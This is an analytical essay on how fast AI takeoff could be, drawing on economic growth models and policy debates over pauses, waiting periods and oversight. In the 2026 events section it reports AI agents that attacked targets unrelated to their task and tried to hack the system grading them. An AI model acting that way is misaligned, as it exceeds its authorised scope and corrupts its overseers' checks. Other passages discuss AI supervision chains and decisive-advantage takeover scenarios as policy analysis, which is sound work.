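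Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average. The best hyperbolic curve missed by 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004. However, Hanson's curve has three eras with adjustable transitions, which give it many more free parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better whether or not it is true.

Growth in each era was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If the next change is of similar size, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from using only three earlier ratios, one of them taken from the growth of animal brains. The same method did badly on timing, since it implies that the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did.

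If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow exponentially but remain finite. It would become infinite in a finite time only if ever-faster eras of growth followed one another without end. If each era lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, the era of two-week doublings would last 18 weeks, the next about 20 hours, and the one after that eight minutes. Infinitely many eras would then fit into little more than 18 weeks. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect such an endless series.

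On his account, a new era would start in a small part of the economy. Like the small AI sector described earlier, that part could grow very fast while total growth stayed ordinary.

### How good are the early figures?

Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for both accounts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single change of pace at that time fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

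Much of the early data is close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other datasets don't provide much of a check. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces most of Kremer's figures to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas, which the economic historian Angus Maddison also relied on heavily for the period before 1500.

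An error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent trend. On DeLong's figures, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or 0.037 per cent a year, and then by 0.061 per cent a year until 1500, so growth seems to have sped up. But nobody knows the population of the world in the year 1 to within a factor of 1.5. If it was 1.5 times DeLong's figure, or 255 million, then growth slowed from 0.042 per cent a year before that date to 0.034 per cent after it.

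Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a reply under Garfinkel's post, but he drew a different conclusion. He argued that discarding the doubtful figures removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration and should leave people less certain. It doesn't support the theory that growth came in a few separate eras, because belief in sharp revolutions rests partly on the same kind of guesswork. The much better data after 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, which a curve made of three plain exponentials fits badly. He also pointed out that a theory with fewer adjustable parts should be considered more likely before looking at the data.

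Garfinkel mainly disputed Kremer's strict claim that the growth rate is proportional to size, which implies an exponent of 2. Any exponent above 1 also leads to infinity in finite time, and it is even harder to rule out 1.2 or 1.5 from the old data than to establish 2. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy whose essays on AI rely partly on this history, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in *A note on historical economic growth* and says he is far from confident in it. Economic history therefore shows that growth rates can change enormously, but it can't show which curve they follow.

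### Why growth stopped accelerating

The recent record is much clearer. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and finally 15 years, ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

Growth in the richest countries has been steadier. Income per person in the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* doesn't find the acceleration that Kurzweil forecast. American output grew by more than 3.5 per cent in only two of the years it covers: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

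Davidson's explanation for the steady growth since about 1880 keeps the older feedback loop between output and population. In the economic models he finds most plausible, as in Jones's equation for research, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population of researchers. These models do not predict acceleration when higher output no longer leads to more people, but they could give super-exponential growth if higher output again produced more workers. A century of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about how an economy would grow if it could manufacture its workers.

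Others may prefer to extrapolate from the last century of growth. In his 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, Davidson lists the objections that growth of 30 per cent a year is far above anything on record and that no part of the economy shows it yet. He replies that growth rates have changed greatly before, and that 120 years of steady growth don't rule out another change.

### Workers that a factory can make

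Digital minds could change this without being cleverer than people. Even if they only matched human professionals and never improved, they could be copied in minutes, and hardware would be the main cost of each copy.

In most economies today, capital grows faster than the workforce. If capital earns about a third of income, as it usually does, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone produces only about 26 per cent more. A firm that doubles both machines and workers can double its output, but workers take twenty years to raise and educate.

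Now suppose a worker with $100,000 of equipment, including any robots the job needs, produces $60,000 of goods a year, and a digital worker of the same ability runs on $20,000 of hardware. An investor can then add both the worker and the equipment for $120,000. Each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year, however much capital there already is. If the owners reinvest half of the output, capital grows by 25 per cent a year, or 15 per cent after replacing the tenth that wears out, so the economy doubles every five years.

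A digital worker can also work day and night. If that triples the output from the same equipment, each dollar of capital produces $1.50, capital grows by 65 per cent a year, and the economy doubles about every 17 months. Running the mind faster would further speed up research or accounting, but not work where a machine sets the pace, such as cutting metal on a lathe.

In both cases, the economy grows far faster than any on record, but at a constant percentage rate. Output grows in proportion to capital, so the exponent p is exactly 1 and output is finite at every date.

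This result depends on being able to make more of everything that production needs, and land is an obvious exception. If fixed natural resources have a weight of one-tenth in production, as in one of Roodman's models, a thousandfold increase in everything else makes each dollar of capital half as productive. In the 65 per cent case, growth would fall to about 28 per cent a year. Copying alone would then make output grow slightly slower than exponentially, though output could still multiply a thousandfold in a generation.

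### Hanson's emulations and Karnofsky's digital people

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson put machines that can replace workers into a standard growth model and found that the growth rate could rise by a factor of ten or more. At first, computers do only a few jobs and make people's work more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, wages fall along with the price of computers.

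His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", whose output doubles about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson assumes that:

- emulation arrives before other kinds of human-level AI;
- employers make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people they can scan;
- markets are competitive and regulation is light, so wages fall to about the cost of running an em;
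- a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a person.

The doubling time of a month comes from two imprecise sources: his history of growth eras and estimates of how quickly a workshop can produce its own weight in machines. The order in which technologies arrive also matters, and AI systems trained by machine learning now look much closer to human level than emulations do. The same economics applies to them, because it depends on the cost of a copy and not on where the original came from. The assumption of light regulation is the most open to doubt, since a government could limit or tax copying, but a country that did so would grow much more slowly than one that didn't.

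Karnofsky makes the same point in *The Duplicator* (2021), where he imagines a machine that instantly copies people. He argues that this alone would cause explosive economic growth, because more output could again mean more people and more ideas. *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* (2021) replaces the machine with software that simulates people living in virtual environments. These digital people need not be more intelligent than we are.

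A digital person could make a temporary copy to handle a task, or run faster to meet a deadline. Researchers could put the same person in two different situations and compare the results, to test claims about education or happiness that social scientists can now only debate. Digital people could live wherever there were computers and energy, including in space. Whoever controlled their virtual environment could also make its rules very hard to change, for example by resetting it whenever its inhabitants tried to remove a leader. Karnofsky worries that such control could make a bad society permanent.

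This is a strong case that human-level minds would be transformative even if their intelligence never grew. It doesn't depend on the disputed figures for ancient population, but it does require cheap hardware and digital people who can do nearly all kinds of work, including physical work through robots.

### How quickly would their numbers grow?

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put a related question to 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting or nearby fields. Their definition of a digital mind was narrower than the one used here because it required a capacity for subjective experience. Respondents also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, though their median probability for any digital mind by then was 40 per cent.

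The survey measured numbers by "welfare capacity", the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a morally significant way. This is not a head count, since one digital mind might have as much welfare capacity as many people. The median answers were:

| Combined welfare capacity equal to that of | Years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| a thousand people | 1 |
| a million people | 2 |
| a billion people | 5 |
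| a trillion people | 10 |

A single forecast through these four medians would show enormously fast growth that slows over time, unlike a diverging curve. Going from a thousand to a million takes one year, or about five weeks per doubling. The next factor of a thousand takes three years, and the last takes five, or about six months per doubling. Each median comes from a separate question, though, so possibly no individual expected this path.

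The hardware used to train a digital mind could run many copies of it at the start, but later growth would need more chips and energy. One respondent estimated that a trillion digital minds would need 10^27 calculations a second if each needs as much computing as a brain, about 10^15. Respondents also mentioned bans, public opposition and a lack of demand for minds that can suffer as possible limits.

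Respondents agreed less than the medians suggest. Excluding those who answered "never", the average time to reach a trillion was nearly 500 years, because a few respondents expected very slow growth. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Assuming a first digital mind by 2040 also favours quick growth afterwards, since it suggests that such minds are fairly easy to make.

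### Two kinds of economic singularity

Copying digital minds gives fast exponential growth, but faster growth than that also requires technology to keep improving. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the literature, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish models in which capital can replicate itself from those in which it can also improve itself. Replication generally raises growth and reduces workers' share of income, and self-improvement raises growth further.

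In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe two kinds of growth that would count as a singularity. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Growth rates rise without limit if machines can do all the work of production and technology keeps improving at a steady pace that doesn't depend on the economy's growth. In the economy where each dollar of capital produces $1.50 a year, technology that improves by 2 per cent a year raises that output to $3 after 35 years and $6 after 70. The growth rate, before subtracting wear and tear, rises from 75 per cent a year to 150 and then 300. Growth is super-exponential, but output remains finite at every date, as in the equation dA/dt = A log A.

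Infinite output requires machines to improve the technology as well. Suppose machines do all the research while a fixed number of people still do part of the work of production, and capital has its usual weight of a third. A 1 per cent improvement in technology then allows the economy to accumulate about 1.5 per cent more capital before diminishing returns set in. Each 1 per cent improvement also makes research β per cent harder, where β is the one in Jones's equation, assuming no work is duplicated. If β is below 1.5, the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work, and output reaches infinity in finite time. Growth slows if β is above 1.5.

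*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimated a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, automating research alone would not be enough for output to reach infinity. But if machines also do all the production, extra capital no longer brings diminishing returns, and output reaches infinity whatever the value of β. If land and other fixed resources have a weight of a tenth, this still happens as long as β is below 10.

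In these equations, full automation makes infinity surprisingly easy to reach. As with other diverging models, any minimum time for building a factory or finishing a round of research removes the infinity, though growth may still accelerate for a very long time before that limit takes effect.

### The last tenth of the work

Full automation is a strict condition, and falling slightly short of it can severely limit growth in output. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, every product requires ten kinds of work, and ten workers do each kind. Machines then become able to do nine of the ten kinds at no cost. If the 90 displaced workers can all move to the remaining job, ten times as many people do it and output rises tenfold, but it can't rise further however much the machines improve. If the displaced workers can't learn the remaining job, output doesn't rise at all.

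Few real products need their inputs in such strict proportions. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when the proportions are fixed. The table shows how far output could rise in the long run if nine-tenths of the work became free.

| How easily the free work can replace the rest | Displaced workers can't do the last job | Displaced workers move to the last job |
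|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | no rise | 10 times |
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Fairly easily (elasticity 1 or more) | no limit | no limit |

The ceiling exists only when the elasticity is below 1. This is why an essential tenth of the work can stop growth, while the tenth of production that depended on land in the earlier calculation only slowed it. Aghion, Jones and Jones connect the problem with Baumol's cost disease, in which work that machines can't speed up, such as nursing or live music, tends to take a rising share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

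A finite ceiling on output can still be very high. At 3 per cent growth, a tenfold rise in output takes 78 years. If it took ten years, growth would average 26 per cent a year, and the eventual limit would matter little to most people living through it. The bottleneck argument rules out infinite output, but it rules out transformative change only if the remaining work is a large share of the total or takes a long time to automate.

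It is also unclear what the last tenth would be. Human-level digital minds would leave physical jobs that robots can't yet do, jobs that the law reserves for people, and services that customers want from a human. Robots might take over the physical jobs within a few years or decades. Demand for human priests, athletes and carers could last indefinitely, but a shortage of these services would not limit the production of goods such as steel.

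### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, asked whether any of this was visible in the statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his analysis, the outcome depends on substitution. Computing keeps getting cheaper, and growth will explode if computing can replace other things easily enough, either in what people buy or in how firms produce.

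Each possibility would have measurable effects. If consumers readily replaced other goods with information, they would spend a growing share of their money on information products as the prices of those products fell. If firms readily replaced workers with computers, capital's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent, computers and software would make up more and more of the capital stock, and productivity would grow faster and faster. In Nordhaus's model, wages would also grow faster for a time.

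Using American data, Nordhaus found that most of the tests failed. Productivity growth had slowed, wage growth had not sped up, and consumers were not shifting their spending as the theory required. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were moving in the direction the theory required, but so slowly that he judged a singularity to be many decades away at the earliest.

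The tests are useful because they identify in advance the signs of an approaching explosion. They work well if computers replace a little more labour every year, but less well if systems become able to do most intellectual work within a few years, because national statistics would lag behind. Nordhaus's results also describe the economy before the present AI boom, so productivity and income figures from the late 2020s will test his question much better.

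Charles Jones expects bottlenecks to remain important. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which he wrote with Christopher Tonetti, measures how much past automation contributed to American growth and uses the results to project the future. Growth accelerates in their projection for the next 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

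Those figures depend on automation spreading through the economy roughly as it has before, one narrow set of tasks after another. Human-level digital minds could take over thousands of tasks at once. But today's systems may stay much better at some tasks than others for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the reviews by Jones and by Trammell and Korinek largely set aside the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. If progress is mostly narrow, projections like Jones and Tonetti's could stay accurate for years even as AI research accelerated.

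## How assumptions about takeoff change plans

If AI research can accelerate while the rest of the economy grows as usual, governments and companies may have to act before the acceleration shows up in economic statistics. Their plans should depend on the kind of takeoff they expect. A discontinuity would skip the weaker systems that could have served as warnings and test cases. The speed of takeoff determines how often institutions can respond. Whether the growth curve diverges makes almost no difference, because every practical plan concerns the finite part of the curve.

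### Rounds of correction

Suppose it takes six months to notice a problem with AI, agree on a remedy and put it into effect, whether the remedy is a law or a change in how developers train their systems. A three-year takeoff leaves time for six rounds of correction, and a six-month takeoff leaves time for one. A jump leaves time for none, so everything has to be right beforehand. But six months is quick for a law. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so a legislature working at that pace would not finish one round in a three-year takeoff.

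The rounds of correction are less useful if progress speeds up along the way, because most of them would rest on experience with systems far weaker than the final ones. Suppose takeoff requires 10,000 times more effective compute, as Davidson guessed, and each half-year brings twice as many doublings as the one before. Effective compute then grows by 16 per cent in the first half-year and 108-fold in the last.

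Institutions can also run short of time if progress speeds up by a constant factor, which leaves the shape of its curve unchanged. In Ord's example, AI makes research steadily ten times faster, so five years of progress at the old pace happens in six months. Institutions that now take six months to make a correction would have to make it in about 18 days to fit in as many corrections for the same amount of progress. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation within companies and society's efforts to understand the technology.

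Divergence does not change these deadlines. In the earlier example of computers that design faster computers, speed reached 32 times its starting level after 3.875 years whether or not it later went to infinity, so a government that wanted a law in force by then would have the same amount of time either way. A rule that applied only after someone proved that growth was divergent would never apply, because no finite record can prove it.

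### What a jump takes away

Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on a chain of supervision. People check one system, which helps them check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Suppose, as an invented example, that a supervisor can reliably check a system up to twice as capable as itself. Fourteen links would then cover a 10,000-fold gain, if developers built the systems in between. A single hundredfold jump would break the chain, because the best supervisor available would be fifty times too weak.

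The chain can still work when progress is fast. If AI systems do most of the checking, all fourteen links might take only a few weeks. Problems arise when a person must review each link and the developer won't wait. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that well-behaved AI systems can monitor the others and stay ahead of them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

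Smooth progress inside a laboratory can also reach everyone else as a series of jumps. If research runs ten times faster than before and the laboratory releases a model every six months, each release brings the public what used to be five years of progress. Ord warns that larger steps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

### Opposed strategies

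In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander explains why the two sides of that debate would prepare differently. Before a sudden takeoff, most people would still think transformative AI was decades away. Researchers would have to work out how to make it safe without trial and error, and whoever built the first system would control what happened next. In a slow takeoff, people would see the change coming and could test systems slightly below human level. But many companies and governments would shape the outcome, and none would be in charge. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you should try to perfect every technical detail in advance, and the more you should build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

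Solving the technical problem in advance is the only usual strategy that needs no warning. Sotala (2016) notes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that if a hard takeoff is possible, getting an AI's values right on the first try becomes much more important. But researchers working in advance may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that it made little sense to slow down in 2023 to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their makers intend). He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and says that today's models offer far more to learn from. That is a good argument against relying on early experiments, but laboratories could have used the time to improve their security, which did not depend on better models.

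Gradual deployment lets developers learn from real use while customers pay for the work. Amodei defends a version he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts talented staff and its rivals copy its safety practices to compete. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example from second place, and that racing towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But gradual deployment relies on lessons from one generation of AI applying to the next, and a discontinuity could make those lessons useless.

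Building public institutions helps if takeoff lasts for years. An agency with technical staff and legal powers can respond much faster than a legislature, which allows more rounds of correction during takeoff. Kokotajlo and many co-authors also propose international arrangements in "AI 2040", a plan he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. They imagine the United States and China being so open with each other about AI research that neither feels it has to race.

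Slowing development makes time for more rounds, but its supporters disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the benefits are so large. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

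The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that the driver needed to stop, but that Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50 km/h. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The comparison assumes that the danger has a sharp edge. If the ground sloped down gradually, a slower driver could feel the slope and brake in time. The choice between slowing and stopping therefore depends partly on how likely a discontinuity is.

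### How a smooth takeoff could produce one winner

Some people who expect a smooth takeoff argue that no project could dominate the world, because its competitors would be only slightly less powerful and could form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to make "complete world domination" possible.

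The argument depends on the difference between calendar time and technological progress. Suppose a country with weapons thirty years ahead of its neighbours' could conquer them. If technology advanced ten times faster, a three-year lead would give it the same superiority, and if technology advanced a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough. The country could gain this advantage without ever jumping above the trend. It could also protect its lead by keeping its own innovations secret while using everyone else's.

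Leaks could undo this advantage. If rivals take a year to copy each innovation, they are one year of progress behind at the old pace, but when technology moves ten times faster, they are behind by what used to be ten years of progress. If copying also becomes ten times faster, perhaps because AI systems help to steal or reconstruct designs, the gap shrinks back to what used to be one year.

A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The historical comparison also has a weakness, because an army sent back thirty years would soon lack the fuel, spare parts and trading partners it depended on, so better weapons might not win the war.

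*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If research became ten times faster and nothing leaked, a three-month lead would grow to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a twelve-month lead to ten years. A twelve-month lead would grow to thirty years only if research became thirty times faster. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

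### Does a pause store up a jump?

A common objection to pausing AI development is that the delayed progress would then happen all at once. If companies stop training large models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they create an overhang, which is unused capacity to train a much more capable model. Suppose the effective compute available for the largest training run triples every year. The first run after a two-year pause could then use nine times as much as the last run before it. Companies would skip the intermediate systems, which might have provided warning signs.

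Even in this case, AI would be no further ahead than if nobody had paused. Progress would return to the old curve in one step, so the world would gain two years but lose the intermediate systems. Regulators could avoid the step by allowing a threefold increase after the pause and requiring tests before allowing another. This would work only if their authority outlasted the pause.

The size of the overhang also depends on what a pause covers. A ban on large training runs leaves researchers free to find better algorithms. A limit on all AI research would slow algorithmic progress too, although existing chips would remain. Either policy could also limit the overhang, because companies that cannot sell better models may buy fewer chips, and some knowledge comes only from training and using large models.

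Anthropic's recent delay has led to disagreement about how much progress continues during a pause. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the delay, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In Lifland's model, that research would make up nearly all of the delay, at least in terms of when dangerous capabilities arrive. He also estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones.

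| Measure | Modelled delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each model, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

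Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the 60–90-day wait highly uncertain. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays progress by five or six days. If it would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore has a stronger effect as AI contributes more to its own improvement. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of UA.News' article.

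A waiting period also sets a minimum generation time for improvements that depend on a new model. By Ord's theorem, that feedback loop could not diverge while the rule was in force, though growth could still be extremely fast. A 60-day minimum allows six generations a year, and if each were twice as capable as the last, capability would rise 64-fold. Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that runaway self-improvement, once started, might take only six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total twelve weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because work with older models would continue.

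### Warnings and responses in 2026

Warnings help only if people act on them, and events in 2026 offer some evidence that people do. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that was being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

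The attack was close to what people who expect a smooth takeoff had predicted, since a weaker system caused minor harm before a stronger one could cause a catastrophe. It also changed what companies did. Amodei cited the attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful models that month to work on safety, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

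Governments did less. Amodei credits the White House with an accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. But UA.News reports that President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down. So was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips AI companies use. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

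On 30 November, both companies made further proposals. Amodei called for a federal law on frontier companies that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. He would also let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he didn't specify the thresholds. OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raising that limit as safety methods improved. It suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, a measure of how accurately it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the limit.

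Anthropic says no incident or suspected incident caused its six-week delay, so the delay is weaker evidence of a response to warnings than OpenAI's pause or Amodei's September essay. The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and it released new products throughout the autumn. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors.

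By early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, companies had changed their practices more than once, but Amodei's speed limit was still a proposal. So six months looks like a reasonable estimate of how long a company takes to make a correction, but an optimistic one for a law.

### Measures that suit several forecasts

Some precautions are useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, though all of them have drawbacks. Ord's proposal that laboratories report their generation times applies especially to pretraining and to later training on tasks that a computer can check. If these times were shrinking, regulators would learn that they had less time to respond, whatever shape the curve eventually took. Laboratories would have to reveal commercially sensitive schedules, but they could do so in confidence. The figures would miss improvements made between models, and a company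 could make a generation look longer by changing what it counted as a new model. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants laboratories to tell the government how much of their research loop they have automated, which would help to cover what the generation times miss.

A threshold for research acceleration would commit a company or government to act when, for example, AI had doubled the speed of research. The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. Suppose the response takes six months:

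| The speedup from AI doubles every | Growth during the response | Highest safe threshold, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| two years | 1.2 times | 84% |
| four months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| month | 64 times | less than 2% |

No threshold works if AI capabilities jump. A low threshold causes false alarms, which delay useful work and make people less likely to take the next alarm seriously. Measurement would also be a problem. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but they stress that both the data and the model behind that estimate are uncertain.

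Faster responses would allow higher thresholds. If regulators could act in one month instead of six, the threshold in the middle row would rise from 35 per cent to 84 per cent. An agency with the power to block a model or extend a waiting period might act that quickly, but a legislature almost certainly could not. Giving an agency these powers would concentrate power over an entire industry. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor.

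Embedded evaluators would make pauses and waiting periods easier to verify. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Companies would have to trust outsiders with their secrets, and the evaluators would need enough independence to report bad news about the companies.

Better security is useful in every kind of takeoff, because a thief can keep developing a stolen model while its makers pause. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. But security also prevents leaks that would help rivals catch up, so the better a leading laboratory protects its models, the more important outside supervision of how it uses its lead becomes.
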